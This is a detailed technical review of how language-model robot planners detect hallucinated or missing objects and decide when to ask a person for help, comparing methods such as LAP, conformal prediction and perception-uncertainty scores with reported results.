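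A robot could also have another language model check whether its plan fits the scene description. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges on 9,852 examples. One was gpt-6-sol, a general OpenAI model. The other five were decision models, which cost much less and return one of several fixed verdicts, with a probability for each verdict.

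The part of the test closest to robot planning contained 2,675 responses that a judge had to compare with a source text. Two judges had almost the same accuracy, about 83 percent when averaged over good and bad responses, but they made very different mistakes. Gpt-6-sol missed 5.9 percent of the bad responses and flagged 28.8 percent of the good ones. A decision model labelled pplx missed 31.5 percent of the bad ones and flagged 3.2 percent of the good ones. Designers need both error rates to choose between them as a check on robot plans, because at these rates gpt-6-sol would interrupt more than a quarter of sound plans and pplx would let nearly a third of faulty ones through.

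The judges' own confidence would help only a little in deciding when to involve a person. Gpt-6-sol stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 88 percent of its decisions, and those decisions included 69 percent of its errors. If a robot asked a person whenever Gpt-6-sol's confidence fell below 0.9, it would ask in about 12 percent of cases and catch about 31 percent of the errors, which is better than asking at random. For the five decision models, the AUROC of confidence as a sign of error averaged between 0.67 and 0.73. Gpt-6-sol had to state its own probabilities and answered only one version of the prompt, so a different wording might give other figures.

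### Expected objects missing from pictures

Tests with pictures are closer to the robot's problem because the model is given the evidence. The original POPE test, which HEAL adapted, consists of questions about whether a named object appears in a picture. In *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, answered 86.3 percent of these questions correctly when the absent objects were random, but 75.9 percent when they were objects that usually occur with those in the picture. A method that made the model attend to the image again raised the lower figure to 80.6 percent. A question about an absent dishwasher belongs with the harder ones, since dishwashers usually appear in kitchens with a sink and a counter.

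These accuracy figures don't show how sure the model was. *MissingBench-Verified* comes closer to measuring this by offering graded answers. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an expected part, such as the engines of an airplane, from each of 118 photographs and asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the unedited photographs, the models recognised that the part was there in 93 to 98 percent of cases. The table gives the percentage of each answer for five of the models on the edited photographs, where "not visible" is correct.

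| Model | Not visible | Hard to see | Clearly visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75.4 | 1.7 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.6 | 16.9 | 25.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.2 | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 47.5 | 0.8 | 51.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1 | 39.8 | 16.1 |

The middle answer, "hard to see", can serve as a rough sign of doubt. Suppose a robot asked for help whenever the model gave that answer. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate of the ten models, it would act on a missing part in 22.9 percent of the photographs, because nearly all of that model's errors were the most confident answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least accurate, it would do so in 16.1 percent. The most accurate model would thus cause more silent failures. The robot would ask far more questions with Claude, but nobody can tell how many of them would be needless, because Guo and colleagues report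 the two "visible" answers together for the unedited photographs.

They chose the photographs to be difficult and call the collection a diagnostic test, so the error rates are higher than a robot would encounter in ordinary rooms. They also argue that a missing essential part is harder to notice than a missing companion object, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. Kitchens without dishwashers are fairly common, so a model may accept that a dishwasher is missing more readily than that an airplane has no engines.

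Guo and colleagues also told the models that a simulated object detector had not found the part. When this message came after the first answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only from 44.1 to 48.3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 75.4 to 82.2. Kimi K2.5 improved more, from 58.5 to 76.3. Many answers therefore stayed wrong despite the correct message. Similarly, in HEAL, some planners kept using absent objects after feedback had named them.

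*Two Causes, Not One* (2025) examines the confidence that models assign internally to parts of an image. When a model missed an object that was there, it had detected the right features but given them low confidence. When it invented an object, it had given high confidence to wrong features. A robot that requested help only when this confidence was low would therefore ask about missed objects but not invented ones. Directing more attention to the high-confidence regions also made the model more confident that the object in question was present.

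Removing the visual evidence can also raise a model's confidence. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that MedGemma, a medical model from Google, had a confidence of 57 out of 100 in its chosen answer with the real breast scan and 95 when the image was blank or missing. Its confidence in the correct answer fell to 10 or less. The confidence of InternVL, a general model, rose from 18.5 to 57.6 on meaningless images. The models were classifying scans, not finding objects, but a robot with a blocked camera would face a similar risk if its planner's confidence depended as little on the image.

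It is less clear where the false object comes from. LLaVA, a widely studied open model, has a vision part that encodes the image and a language part that writes the answer. In *NoLan* (2026), the vision part alone identified whether an object was present with 83 percent accuracy on questions where the full model hallucinated. The language part had apparently failed to use this evidence. But *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the error seems to start earlier. The image showed a skateboarder and no bench, yet a probe of LLaVA's internal state found a high probability of a bench at certain places in the image. This single example shows only that such cases occur. If the error arises in the language part, a separate reading of the same image could catch it, but if the image encoding is already wrong, the robot needs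 a different detector or another view.

### From answers to robot plans

Researchers record models' confidence on tests of absent objects. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) calibrates the stated confidence of four vision-language models on POPE and a related test, on the grounds that calibration tends to be harder where hallucination is severe. A search found no studies that log robot planners' confidence on plans with absent objects, so extending findings from question answering to robots is an inference.

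Two studies come close to addressing this question. Yin and colleagues prompted their planner to state its confidence, but their kitchen tasks don't include requests for missing objects. Another of their prompts limits the model to a list of objects in the scene, which would itself discourage a plan with an imaginary object. Sobczak and colleagues score instructions involving missing objects, but a separate agent produces the score before any plan exists, so the score doesn't measure how confident the planner would have been.

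The inference is well supported in some respects. Planners use the same kinds of model as the question-answering tests, and help-request systems use the same confidence signals. The tests with pictures also show that a model can give its most confident answer when an expected object is missing.

But a robot planner, unlike a model that answers trivia questions, usually has the right answer in its prompt, so conflicting evidence could lower its score for "open the dishwasher" enough that the robot asks for help. In KnowNo, the planner also scores "an option not listed here", which might get enough probability to trigger a question.

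Researchers could test this directly with HEAL's scenes by running a planner on each task twice, with and without the needed object in the scene description, and logging every option's score. If the dishwasher step scored about as high in both runs, robot planning would have the same kind of confident errors as question answering. If it scored much lower without the dishwasher, a suitable threshold could turn many of those errors into help requests.

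## LAP: checking a plan's objects before deciding to ask

If a planner's score stays high when the dishwasher is missing, a designer can correct the score before the robot acts on it. In *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language Model Planners*, Mullen and Manocha (2024) multiply each option's probability by a feasibility score from 0 to 1, which should be low when the option is impossible or unsafe in the scene. The rest of the system follows KnowNo.

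Mullen and Manocha, of the University of Maryland, have published the method under three titles. The first version, *Towards Robots That Know When They Need Help*, came out in March 2024, and LAP followed in October. In June 2025 they renamed it *LBAP* and recast the combination of scores as Bayesian inference. The LBAP paper appeared that October at IROS, a large robotics conference. In both 2024 abstracts, they warn that hallucinations can keep a robot from asking for help, as in the dishwasher case, but they left that warning out of the 2025 abstract.

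### Three feasibility scores

For each option, LAP computes

final score = (planner's probability for the option) × (feasibility score of the option)

and puts the option in the prediction set if the result is above the threshold. There are three ways to get the feasibility score, and a designer can multiply them together.

To compute the list score, a program picks out the objects named in an option and looks for each name in the scene description. The score is 1 if all of them are there and 0 if any is missing. In a kitchen with knives, a counter, a sink and a drawer, "put the knives in the dishwasher" scores 0, so the planner's confidence of 0.95 becomes 0. The planner reads the same description, but Mullen and Manocha note that planners invent objects anyway, especially when the command names them.

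The detector score goes back to the camera images. An open-vocabulary detector, a vision-language model that can look for any object by name, gives a probability for each object in the option, and LAP takes the average:

detector score = (1/n) × Σ p(object | image)

where n is the number of objects in the option. If the detector finds the object in the same place as something already on the list, the score drops to 0, because two names for one spot usually indicate a hallucination. A "dishwasher" that turns up exactly where the list has a cabinet would score 0 for this reason.

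Averaging can let through plans that combine real and absent objects. Suppose the detector gives the knives 0.9 and the dishwasher 0.1, at a spot where the list has no object. The average is 0.5, so a planner probability of 0.95 becomes 0.475, which still passes a threshold of 0.2. Using the lowest detector probability instead would give 0.095 and exclude the option.

To get the self-check score, the system shows the language model the list of objects and one option, asks "Is this possible and safe given the provided knowledge of the scene?", and reads the probability of the answer "True". Unlike the other two scores, this one can reflect danger. In the two-bowl example, the plastic bowl scored 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.41, so the robot asked which bowl the person meant. If the self-check gave the plastic bowl 0.95 and the metal bowl 0.05, the final scores would be 0.46 and 0.02, and the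 robot would microwave the plastic bowl without asking. A designer can add other conditions to the question, such as requiring the robot to stay in a certain area.

### Which scores are independent of the planner

The list score and the detector score don't use the planner's confidence, so a strong prior that kitchens have dishwashers can't raise them. But the list score depends on the scene description that the planner read. If that description wrongly includes a dishwasher, the check shares the planner's error, and an option that uses the dishwasher scores 1. The detector score can contradict the list, so it can check both the plan and the list against the scene, as long as the same detector didn't produce the list.

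The self-check is not independent of the planner, because in the main experiments GPT-4 wrote the options, chose among them and judged whether they were feasible. A prior that put a dishwasher into the plan could also lead the model to call the plan possible. Some models in HEAL noted that a washing machine was missing but planned to use it anyway. The two solved examples that Mullen and Manocha print for this prompt may not help much, because neither involves an absent object. One puts a metal bowl in a microwave (labeled false) and the other picks up an orange (labeled true).

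In another test, GPT-3.5 Turbo did the self-check while a different model did the planning. The help rate rose by less than 4 percent on average. Mullen and Manocha suggest this setup as a way to save money, but did not examine whether a second model catches errors that the planning model repeats.

### A missing cup and a mug

Suppose someone asks a robot for "the cup". The scene description is accurate and lists a mug but no cup. The threshold is 0.15. The scores in the table below are illustrative, and the options it omits share the small remainder.

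| | Planner's score | After the list check | Options that pass before the check | Options that pass after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: cup | 0.90 | 0 | Cup | None |
| Case 1: mug | 0.06 | 0.06 | | |
| Case 2: cup | 0.75 | 0 | Cup and mug | Mug |
| Case 2: mug | 0.20 | 0.20 | | |

In case 1, only the cup passes without the check, so the robot sets off to fetch something that isn't there. The check prevents this silent failure by rejecting the cup, which leaves no passing options.

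In case 2, both options pass without the check, so the robot asks, and the person can say whether the mug will do. The check removes the cup and leaves the mug as the only option, so the robot brings the mug without asking. That is fine if the person wants coffee but wrong if they need a measuring cup. The planner's 0.20 doesn't distinguish these situations, because it estimates how likely "mug" was to be the right answer when "cup" was also an option, not how likely the person is to accept a mug instead. HEAL's models made the same kind of substitution when they planned to turn on a shower because there was no washing machine.

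In Mullen and Manocha's example of LAP, a person asks for "my coffee cup from the living room", and the scene holds a cup, a mug, a cat, a table and a couch. The planner gives 0.45 to "pick up coffee cup", 0.35 to picking up the mug, and 0.1 each to picking up the cup and going to the table. LAP multiplies these scores by feasibility scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, respectively. The mug then has 0.315 and nothing else has more than 0.09, so LAP picks up the mug. Mullen and Manocha present this as an improvement because a method without the check would either go for the "coffee cup", which is not in the scene's object list, or ask for help. But either the cup or the mug could be the one the person drinks coffee from, so asking seems like the better choice.

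### Why the check removes questions

Multiplying an option's score by a feasibility score between 0 and 1 never raises it, so at a fixed threshold this can remove options from the prediction set but not add them. The effect on the robot's behaviour depends on how many options pass the threshold before and after the multiplication.

| Passing before the check | Passing after the check | What changes |
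|---|---|---|
| Several | Several | Nothing; the robot still asks |
| Several | One | The robot acts instead of asking |
| One | One | Nothing; the robot still acts |
| One or several | None | Depends on the rule for an empty set |

The check can therefore lead to a new question only by emptying the set of options, not by adding a second option, and only if the robot treats an empty set as a reason to ask.

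This also explains how the check can reduce the number of questions without reducing coverage. KnowNo's threshold depends only on the score of the correct option in each calibration scenario. As long as the list check gives every correct option a 1, those scores and the threshold stay the same. The check then removes only wrong options, so the sets contain the right answer as often as before but include fewer wrong ones. If the check wrongly gives a correct option a 0, that scenario counts toward the permitted failure rate. Once the share of such scenarios exceeds that rate, the threshold drops to 0, every option passes, and the robot asks about everything.

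### When no option passes

Mullen and Manocha give two conflicting rules for whether the robot asks for help when the set is empty. In their method section, the robot acts if the set contains exactly one option and asks the person otherwise, so it would ask in case 1 above. Their definition of the help rate, however, counts a help request only when the set has more than one option, which excludes an empty set. The caption of their method diagram uses the same condition. The October 2024 paper never mentions an empty set, and the appendix has only a promise to release the code after acceptance, so it is unclear from the text what the robot does. A team that builds on LAP should check how the code handles this case.

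The difference matters most for missing objects. In the ten tasks with missing objects from the earlier mix of 100, all four of the planner's options named the absent object, and "an option not listed here" scored only 0.02. The list check sets the four options to 0, and the fifth stays below the threshold of 0.2, so all ten sets are empty. If the robot asks whenever the set doesn't have exactly one member, it asks in those ten tasks, and total success rises from 85 to 95 percent, provided the person can sort the problem out. If an empty set doesn't trigger a request, the ten tasks still fail, although the robot no longer heads for a dishwasher that isn't there. If the software instead falls back on the highest remaining score, the robot in case 1 would bring the mug, which the planner had rated at 6 percent.

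KnowNo rarely produces an empty set. Its five scores add up to 1, so the highest is at least 0.2, and any threshold below that leaves at least one option in the set. LAP's products don't add up to 1, so empty sets are common.

The 2024 formula leaves out the last step of Bayes' rule in its usual form, which would divide the products by their total so that they add up to 1 again. In case 1, this rescaling would discard the most useful information, which is that nearly all of the planner's confidence went to something that isn't there. The total is 0.10, so the mug would rise from 0.06 to 0.60. If the remaining 0.04 belonged to "an option not listed here", that option would rise to 0.40 and the robot would ask. If it were spread evenly over three options that name objects in the scene, each would end at about 0.13, just under the threshold, and the robot would bring the mug. In case 2, the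 mug would rise from 0.20 to 0.80, and the robot would take it with more apparent confidence than before.

Other systems have a clearer rule. Wang and colleagues' planner acts when it has a single option and requests help otherwise, including when the set is empty. However, it sends the same kind of request whether it has too many options or none. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) separates these cases. Its vision-language model checks actions proposed by a robot's trained control policy and can include "none of the above" in the prediction set. The robot asks a clarifying question when the instruction is ambiguous, and calls for a person to step in when it can't do the task. This distinction helps because a person can respond more usefully to "there is no cup here" than to "which one?" when there is nothing to choose from.

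### Results in simulation and in a kitchen

Mullen and Manocha compared LAP with KnowNo on tasks that Ren and colleagues had written, with GPT-4 as the planner. In place of a calibrated threshold, they tried values from 0.0000001 to 0.7, recorded the success rate and the help rate at each one, and plotted one against the other. The area under that curve summarises the trade-off, and a larger area means more success for the same amount of help. (It is a different measure from AUROC.)

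| | LAP | KnowNo |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tabletop: help rate at 60% success | 8.9% | 30.1% |
| Simulated tabletop: area under the curve | 0.780 | 0.699 |
| Real kitchen: help rate at 70% success | 42% | 63% |
| Real kitchen: area under the curve | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The tabletop figures use the list score alone, and the kitchen figures use the list score multiplied by the self-check. At equal success the two methods fail equally often, in 40 of every 100 tabletop tasks, but LAP asks fewer questions and completes more tasks unaided. Even if every question led to a success, LAP must have completed at least 51 of every 100 tabletop tasks on its own, while the minimum for KnowNo is 30. Both success rates in the table are well below the 85 percent that Ren and colleagues aimed for. LAP did better at almost all success levels in simulation and at all of them in the kitchen, but its margin varied.

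In a simple baseline, GPT-4 labelled its answer "Certain" or "Uncertain". This reached about 77 percent success in the simulation, with a help rate nearly as good as LAP's at that success level. Mullen and Manocha saw a similar trend in the kitchen. Another baseline, in which GPT-4 wrote out the prediction set itself, stayed below 60 percent success in the simulation and struggled even more in the kitchen, which was more complex and ambiguous.

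The treatment of empty sets may affect the help rates. At high thresholds, even KnowNo's set can be empty because no option scores above the threshold, and such scenes are counted as ones without help. If the robot asks for help in those scenes, both methods ask more often than the table shows. The paper doesn't report how many sets were empty.

Since nobody in these tasks asks for a missing object, absent objects appear only in the planner's wrong options, like the kettle chips that weren't on the counter. Removing such an option leaves the right one and avoids a needless question. Mullen and Manocha credit the list score with removing many hallucinated objects and destinations in the kitchen, and the self-check with helping on unsafe requests. The results give little evidence of how often a robot would bring the mug when someone asks for a cup and there isn't one.

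The kitchen test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot without an arm. It drove to the object it had chosen, and a person put the object in its basket. A run counted as a success if the robot picked the right actions, came within a metre of the target and faced it. The 70 percent success rate therefore reflects only choices and navigation, whereas failed grasps lowered KnowNo's figures on a robot with an arm.

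Mullen and Manocha also tried training in place of a check, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on simulated tasks and holding back some kinds of ambiguity for testing. Help rates rose by 14 percent on average, mainly because the model did worse on the kinds it hadn't seen. Fine-tuning the step that scores the options lowered help rates by less than 5 percent, again with more questions on the unseen kinds. LAP with an untuned GPT-4 did better than either in most cases. A list check needs no training, so it doesn't have this trouble with new situations.

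### A detector that corrected LLaVA

Most of the tests gave the planner a perfect list of objects. In a test of 20 scenarios, Mullen and Manocha had LLaVA write the list from camera images instead. In 4 of them, LLaVA listed objects that weren't there. The list score can't catch these errors. The detector score, which checks the image again for each object, was "very useful" for screening them out, but the paper gives no success or help rates for this test.

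The test used only 20 scenarios because people had to check every list by hand. The observed rate of 4 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 8 to 42 percent. Even 8 percent would be a problem for a robot that prepares several meals a day.

In the other 16 scenarios the list score did better than the detector score, as it had in the simulation. Mullen and Manocha think this is because the detector's probabilities left the options closer together, while the list score gives each option either 0 or 1. A robot therefore gains less from a second look when its list is more accurate, and a designer has to know how often the list is wrong before choosing between the two scores.

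### What a list of names can't settle

Mullen and Manocha call perception the main limitation of their method, and they add that their tasks only involve picking things up and putting them down. In such tasks, nearly every option mentions all the objects it needs. Options in other household tasks can leave some out. "Wash the knives" mentions only the knives, so it passes the list check even if the planner would go on to use a dishwasher that isn't there. The error appears only when a later step mentions the dishwasher. Some objects also don't exist until partway through a task. A plan to cut an apple and put the slices on a plate mentions slices, which can't be on the list at the start.

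Synonyms cause the opposite error, in which a plan that would have worked fails the check. If a planner writes "washing machine" where the list has "washer", as in HEAL's renaming test, the plan gets a list score of 0. This could happen often with the odd wordings in Ren and colleagues' instructions, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, because the planner usually has to translate those words into names on the list, and an option that repeats them fails. A program could accept names with similar meanings, but then "cup" might match "mug", and a plan for a cup would pass in a room that has only a mug. How loosely to match depends on which error does more damage in a given home.

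The list also covers only what the robot has seen, so a cup in a closed cupboard or the next room gets the same list score as a cup that doesn't exist. Taken literally, the rule even blocks a sensible search, because "open the cupboard and look for the cup" names the cup and so scores 0. The detector score has much the same problem, since the camera can't see through a cupboard door. The self-check could in principle approve a search, but its question is whether the action is possible "given the provided knowledge of the scene", which steers the model back to the list. A robot using LAP in a real home would need a separate rule for search steps that applies the check to the cupboard instead of the cup.

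## Separate scores for what the robot sees and what it plans

LAP multiplies the planner's probability by its feasibility scores, so a low product doesn't show whether the robot saw the scene badly or planned badly. Looking again can improve a poor view but won't repair a bad plan. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two scores. Perception uncertainty is doubt about which objects the camera shows, and decision uncertainty is doubt about whether a plan follows a set of formal rules. The paper calls both numbers uncertainty scores, but a higher number means less doubt, so "perception score" and "decision score" are clearer names.

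The system uses a small version of LLaVA to recognise objects and write the plan. The robot first computes the perception score. If the score is below 0.7, the robot takes another image by rotating the camera, switching to a different camera or waiting briefly, and repeats this until the score reaches 0.7. The model then writes a plan, which the robot carries out if the decision score is also at least 0.7.

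### The runner-up sets the perception score

The perception score runs conformal prediction in reverse. KnowNo starts with a target such as 85 percent and finds the threshold that reaches it. Bhatt and colleagues start with a threshold that admits only the top label and work out the coverage that goes with it:

1. A classifier gives a probability to every class it knows, such as "car" or "stop sign". The probabilities add up to 1.
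2. The researchers run the classifier on calibration objects with known labels. For each one they record κ, which is 1 minus the probability of the correct class.
3. For a new object, the robot takes the probability of the runner-up, the class in second place. A threshold at this value shuts out the runner-up and everything below it.
4. The perception score is the share of calibration objects whose correct class scored above that threshold.

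As a formula, this is

perception score = ∫ f(κ) dκ from 0 to c, where c = 1 − (probability of the runner-up)

and f is the density of κ, which the researchers estimate from the calibration objects.

Suppose the classifier scores the steel-fronted cabinet 0.97 for "dishwasher" and 0.02 for "cabinet". Then c is 0.98. If the correct class scored above 0.02 for 96 of 100 calibration objects, the perception score is 0.96, so the robot doesn't take another image. Now suppose the classifier gives "dishwasher" 0.50 and "cabinet" 0.45, and the correct class scored above 0.45 for 65 of the 100 calibration objects. The perception score is 0.65, so the robot takes another image. The robot therefore checks again when two labels have similar scores, but not when the classifier is confident in the wrong label.

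The formula doesn't include the probability of the top label. If a classifier with 20 classes gives its top label only 0.30 and spreads the rest evenly, the other 19 classes get about 0.04 each, and the perception score is nearly as high as for the false dishwasher. The score detects a close rival label, much as KnowNo detects a second bowl.

Bhatt and colleagues describe the score as a lower bound on the probability that the label is right. That is too strong for a single object, because conformal prediction needs a threshold fixed in advance, and this one depends on the object. The calibration does support a weaker claim, that among all objects resembling the calibration set, no more than about 30 percent should have a wrong label that still scores at least 0.7. False dishwasher detections could easily fall within that 30 percent.

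The classifier also cannot report that an object is absent, because it always picks from a fixed set of classes. Even a bare wall gets a label if the system passes that part of the image to the classifier. A designer could add a "none of these" class, like KnowNo's fifth option, but would need labelled examples of it, and the classifier might still give that class a score of 0.01 for the steel cabinet. An object that the system overlooks gets no label and no score.

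### The decision score

For their driving tests, Bhatt and colleagues wrote ten rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, next or eventually. For example, a vehicle must not move forward at a red light, and it must wait if there is a pedestrian. A program converts the written plan into a chain of states, one for each phrase, and the first state lists the objects seen in the image. Software called a model checker then tests the chain against a rule and returns pass or fail.

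Model checking gets much slower as the rules mention more conditions, so the vehicle doesn't use it on the road. The researchers ran it beforehand on plans for 400 simulated images. They also asked LLaVA whether each of its plans followed the rules, and recorded the probability of the answer "Y". On the road, the vehicle only asks LLaVA this question and converts the probability of "Y" into a decision score with the same formula as before, with "N" as the runner-up.

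So at the moment of decision, the score is the planner's judgement of its own plan, adjusted using a record of past plans. LAP's self-check has the same weakness. The record is also one-sided, because the paper defines the calibration set to contain only plans that passed. If LLaVA had given "Y" 0.95 to dozens of plans that broke the rules, those plans would not affect the score.

The decision score can still catch some missing objects. In one published scene, the task mentions a traffic light but the image shows none. The perception score is high because the model recognises everything in the image, but the decision score is low. Bhatt and colleagues wrote a rule for a tabletop robot that is even closer to the dishwasher case. If no block is in view, the robot must locate the block instead of grabbing it. A kitchen robot could have a similar rule for dishwashers, but the rule checks the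 list of recognised objects, so a plan to open a dishwasher passes if the classifier wrongly reports one.

### What the second look contributed

According to the paper's abstract, the framework reduced variability by up to 40 percent and raised task success by up to 5 percent. "Task success" here means the probability that a plan follows the ten rules, not that a vehicle completed its route. The table averages results over 50 real driving scenes, some from the team's ground robot and some from nuScenes, a public driving dataset.

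| Model | Second look | Perception score | Decision score | Probability of following the rules (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.842 | 0.279 | not reported |
| Original | Yes | 0.936 | 0.306 | 0.316 (0.180) |
| Fine-tuned on all images | Yes | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.933 (0.048) |
| Fine-tuned without doubtful images | Yes | 0.936 | 0.955 | 0.959 (0.025) |

The 40 and 5 percent come from comparing the two fine-tuned models. Both use the second look, so it can't explain the difference. The models differ because one was trained without images that had low perception scores. In the table, leaving those images out improves the result by 2.6 percentage points, and the larger figure probably comes from an earlier stage of training.

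Fine-tuning did far more than either. It tripled the probability of following the rules, while the second look alone raised the decision score only from 0.279 to 0.306, far below the 0.7 the vehicle needs before it acts. The paper gives no rule-following figure for the original model without a second look, so readers can't tell from these scenes how much the extra images improved the plans.

Part of the rise in the perception score is also built in, because the robot keeps taking images until the score passes 0.7. A test in simulation gives better evidence. When Bhatt and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, recognition accuracy rose from 0.632 to 0.947, and the average number of extra looks rose from 0.29 to 3.65. The probability of following the rules rose from 0.857 to 0.981, but the extra looks may account for only part of that gain because the team moved the thresholds for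 both scores together.

In the 50 real scenes, four plans from the best model broke a rule, and all four had decision scores below 0.7. Refusing plans that scored below 0.7 would have cut violations from 8 percent to zero, but the paper doesn't report how many good plans the vehicle would also have refused. With at most 46 plans left, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

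### Systems that look again, or ask, when in doubt

*Seeing with Partial Certainty* (Xu, Kamat and Menassa, 2025) uses conformal prediction to help a wheelchair robot match a description such as "the bedroom" to a room. The system compares the description with overhead pictures of the rooms and keeps every room whose similarity score passes a calibrated threshold. If several rooms remain, the robot asks the person instead of taking a second look.

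Xu and colleagues tested their calibrated system on 1,504 rooms from Matterport3D, a collection of scanned buildings. Always choosing the best match succeeded about 12 percent of the time. When a language model listed the possible rooms itself, the system asked for help in 15 percent of cases and succeeded in about 19 percent. At the same help rate, the calibrated system succeeded in 31 percent. Xu and colleagues warn that vision-language models misidentify places with high confidence, but their test doesn't include requests without a match, because a language model wrote each description from a picture of a real room.

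*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) describes a planner that responds to doubt by moving the camera. If a fact matters to the plan and the planner's confidence falls below a threshold, typically 0.7, the planner adds a "look closer" step. On a real robot, this might bring a camera on the wrist from 50 to 20 centimetres away, or combine it with an overhead view. In the paper's analysis, a closer look improves the plan's expected success if

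uncertainty > (cost of looking) / (information gained by looking)

Suppose the penalty for looking is 0.1 and the gain is 0.5, a ratio of 0.2. The robot should look if it is 40 percent unsure about the dishwasher, but not if it is 3 percent unsure. This rule is sensible as long as the robot's uncertainty is accurate. When the robot hallucinates a dishwasher, its uncertainty is too low, so under the rule it skips the look that would expose the error. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a survey, similarly argues that a plausible interpretation can't replace observation, because a model may interpret a scene confidently without having viewed the relevant part.

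### Systems that look whatever the scores

*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel et al., 2026) describes a robot that checks the scene before and after every action. The planning software already stores what each action requires and what it should achieve. For example, to put something into a receptacle, the robot must be holding the object, and the receptacle must be in view and open. Before acting, the robot photographs the scene and asks Gemini, Google's vision-language model, about each condition in five different wordings. After acting, it checks the expected result in the same way. If a condition fails, the robot corrects its record of the scene and makes a new plan.

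The robot takes the first photograph whether or not there is doubt, but it moves to a second viewpoint only if the five answers disagree or Gemini judges the view insufficient. Gemini then suggests a direction, such as "left" or "closer". Putting something into a receptacle takes at least 18 queries before the action, 15 about the conditions and three about the view.

This robot succeeded in 88 percent of 100 real trials with household tasks, compared with 76 and 69 percent for two earlier systems. Something unexpected, such as a dropped object, happened in 72 of the trials. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 66.5 percent of trials with both checks, 53.0 percent with only the check after the action, and 41.5 percent with only the check before it. The later check helped more partly because the simulation deliberately made half of all grasps and cuts fail, and these failures can be detected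 only after the action.

These tests concern objects that moved, fell or stayed closed. Oloo and colleagues assume that the robot can detect the objects it needs, so no trial involves a dishwasher that was never there. If Gemini mistook the steel cabinet for a dishwasher in all five wordings and judged the view sufficient, the robot would go ahead. The check after the action might then report that the dishwasher is still closed. The new plan would probably be to try opening it again, because the correction would not address whether the dishwasher exists.

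### Planning for several possible scenes

A robot can also keep track of its uncertainty about the scene and plan around it. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026), the planner uses a probability for each fact, such as "the bowl is inside the cabinet". A vision-language model answers "true", "false" or "null" for every fact, where "null" means that the image doesn't provide enough evidence. If "null" is the most likely answer, the fact gets 0.5 for that image, which leaves the robot's earlier estimate unchanged. Otherwise, the fact gets the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

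The system then lists the most likely complete scenes until their probabilities add up to a target, and looks for one plan that works in all of them. If a bowl may be in a closed cabinet, the robot opens the cabinet before reaching for the bowl. This plan works whether or not the bowl is there, so the robot doesn't have to find out first.

After every action, the robot takes a new image and updates its probabilities, however certain it is. It replans if the scenes it planned for have become too unlikely, the next action might not be possible in one of them, or the plan has ended without reaching the goal. The new images are partly meant to catch what Azran and colleagues call "hallucinated certainty", in which the model is confident at first but becomes less so as the robot approaches. The robot won't catch a hallucination this way if the model stays confident. It takes the images from wherever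 it happens to be, because Azran and colleagues leave the deliberate choice of viewpoints to later work.

On simulated household tasks with GPT-4.1, the system succeeded in 86.7 percent of simple tasks, 57.1 percent of medium ones and 66.7 percent of hard ones. A version that treated each answer as either true or false succeeded in 40.0, 21.4 and 0 percent. The comparison excludes some types of task on which the planning software hung.

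The facts cover where objects are and whether they are open, but not whether they exist, because the planning problem lists the objects in advance. Suppose a designer added the fact "there is a dishwasher", with a probability of 0.6 and a target of 0.8. The robot would have to plan for scenes with and without a dishwasher. No plan can put knives into a dishwasher that isn't there, so the search would fail, which could prompt a help request. Azran and colleagues suggest that the user can adjust the target when the search finds no plan. But with a target of 0.5, the robot would plan only for the scene with the dishwasher and go ahead. At a probability of 0.97, it would go ahead even with a target of 0.8.

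### One mistake behind several checks

Azran and colleagues combine a new reading with the old estimate by multiplying the odds. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that there is a dishwasher and the model gives it 0.8, the odds become 4 to 1. A second image with the same answer raises them to 16 to 1, and a third to 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.985. This is right if each answer is independent evidence. If the model mistakes the same steel front for a dishwasher each time, the second and third looks add no evidence, but the robot's estimate still rises from 0.8 to about 0.985.

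Their guarantee rules this out by assumption. It requires the model to lean towards the truth by at least a margin γ on every fact whenever it has the evidence to answer. If the scene stays fixed, the true scene will then be among those the robot plans for after T readings, where

T > (ln n − ln θ) / (ρ × ln((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)))

Here n is the number of facts, θ is the target probability, and ρ is how often the robot can see the hardest-to-see fact. With 20 facts, a target of 0.8, a ρ of 0.5 and a γ of 0.2, the robot needs 16 readings. If the model's readings of the dishwasher are wrong more often than right, each further reading makes the estimate worse.

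The same thing can happen within a single decision. In the system of Bhatt and colleagues, the planner and the classifier share the vision part of LLaVA, and the formal check uses the objects the system reports. A hallucinated dishwasher would affect the plan, the perception score and the facts used in the check, so all three would agree. A plan to open that dishwasher passes the check and, if the perception score is high, becomes a fine-tuning example.

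Quartey warns about this kind of agreement. If a robot links a phrase to the wrong object, the mistake can affect the task description, the instructions to the arm and the updated map of the scene. He adds that multiplying the confidence of such components is unjustified unless one accounts for what they share. Scene updates in his own system, REALM, can become circular. After a planned move, REALM predicts where the object now is. In his experiments, an image-generation model then used that prediction to produce pictures of the changed scene, and the depth also came from the prediction. These pictures can make the map look consistent, but they can't reveal that the robot dropped the object. Quartey says physical observations would have to test this when the robot is in use.

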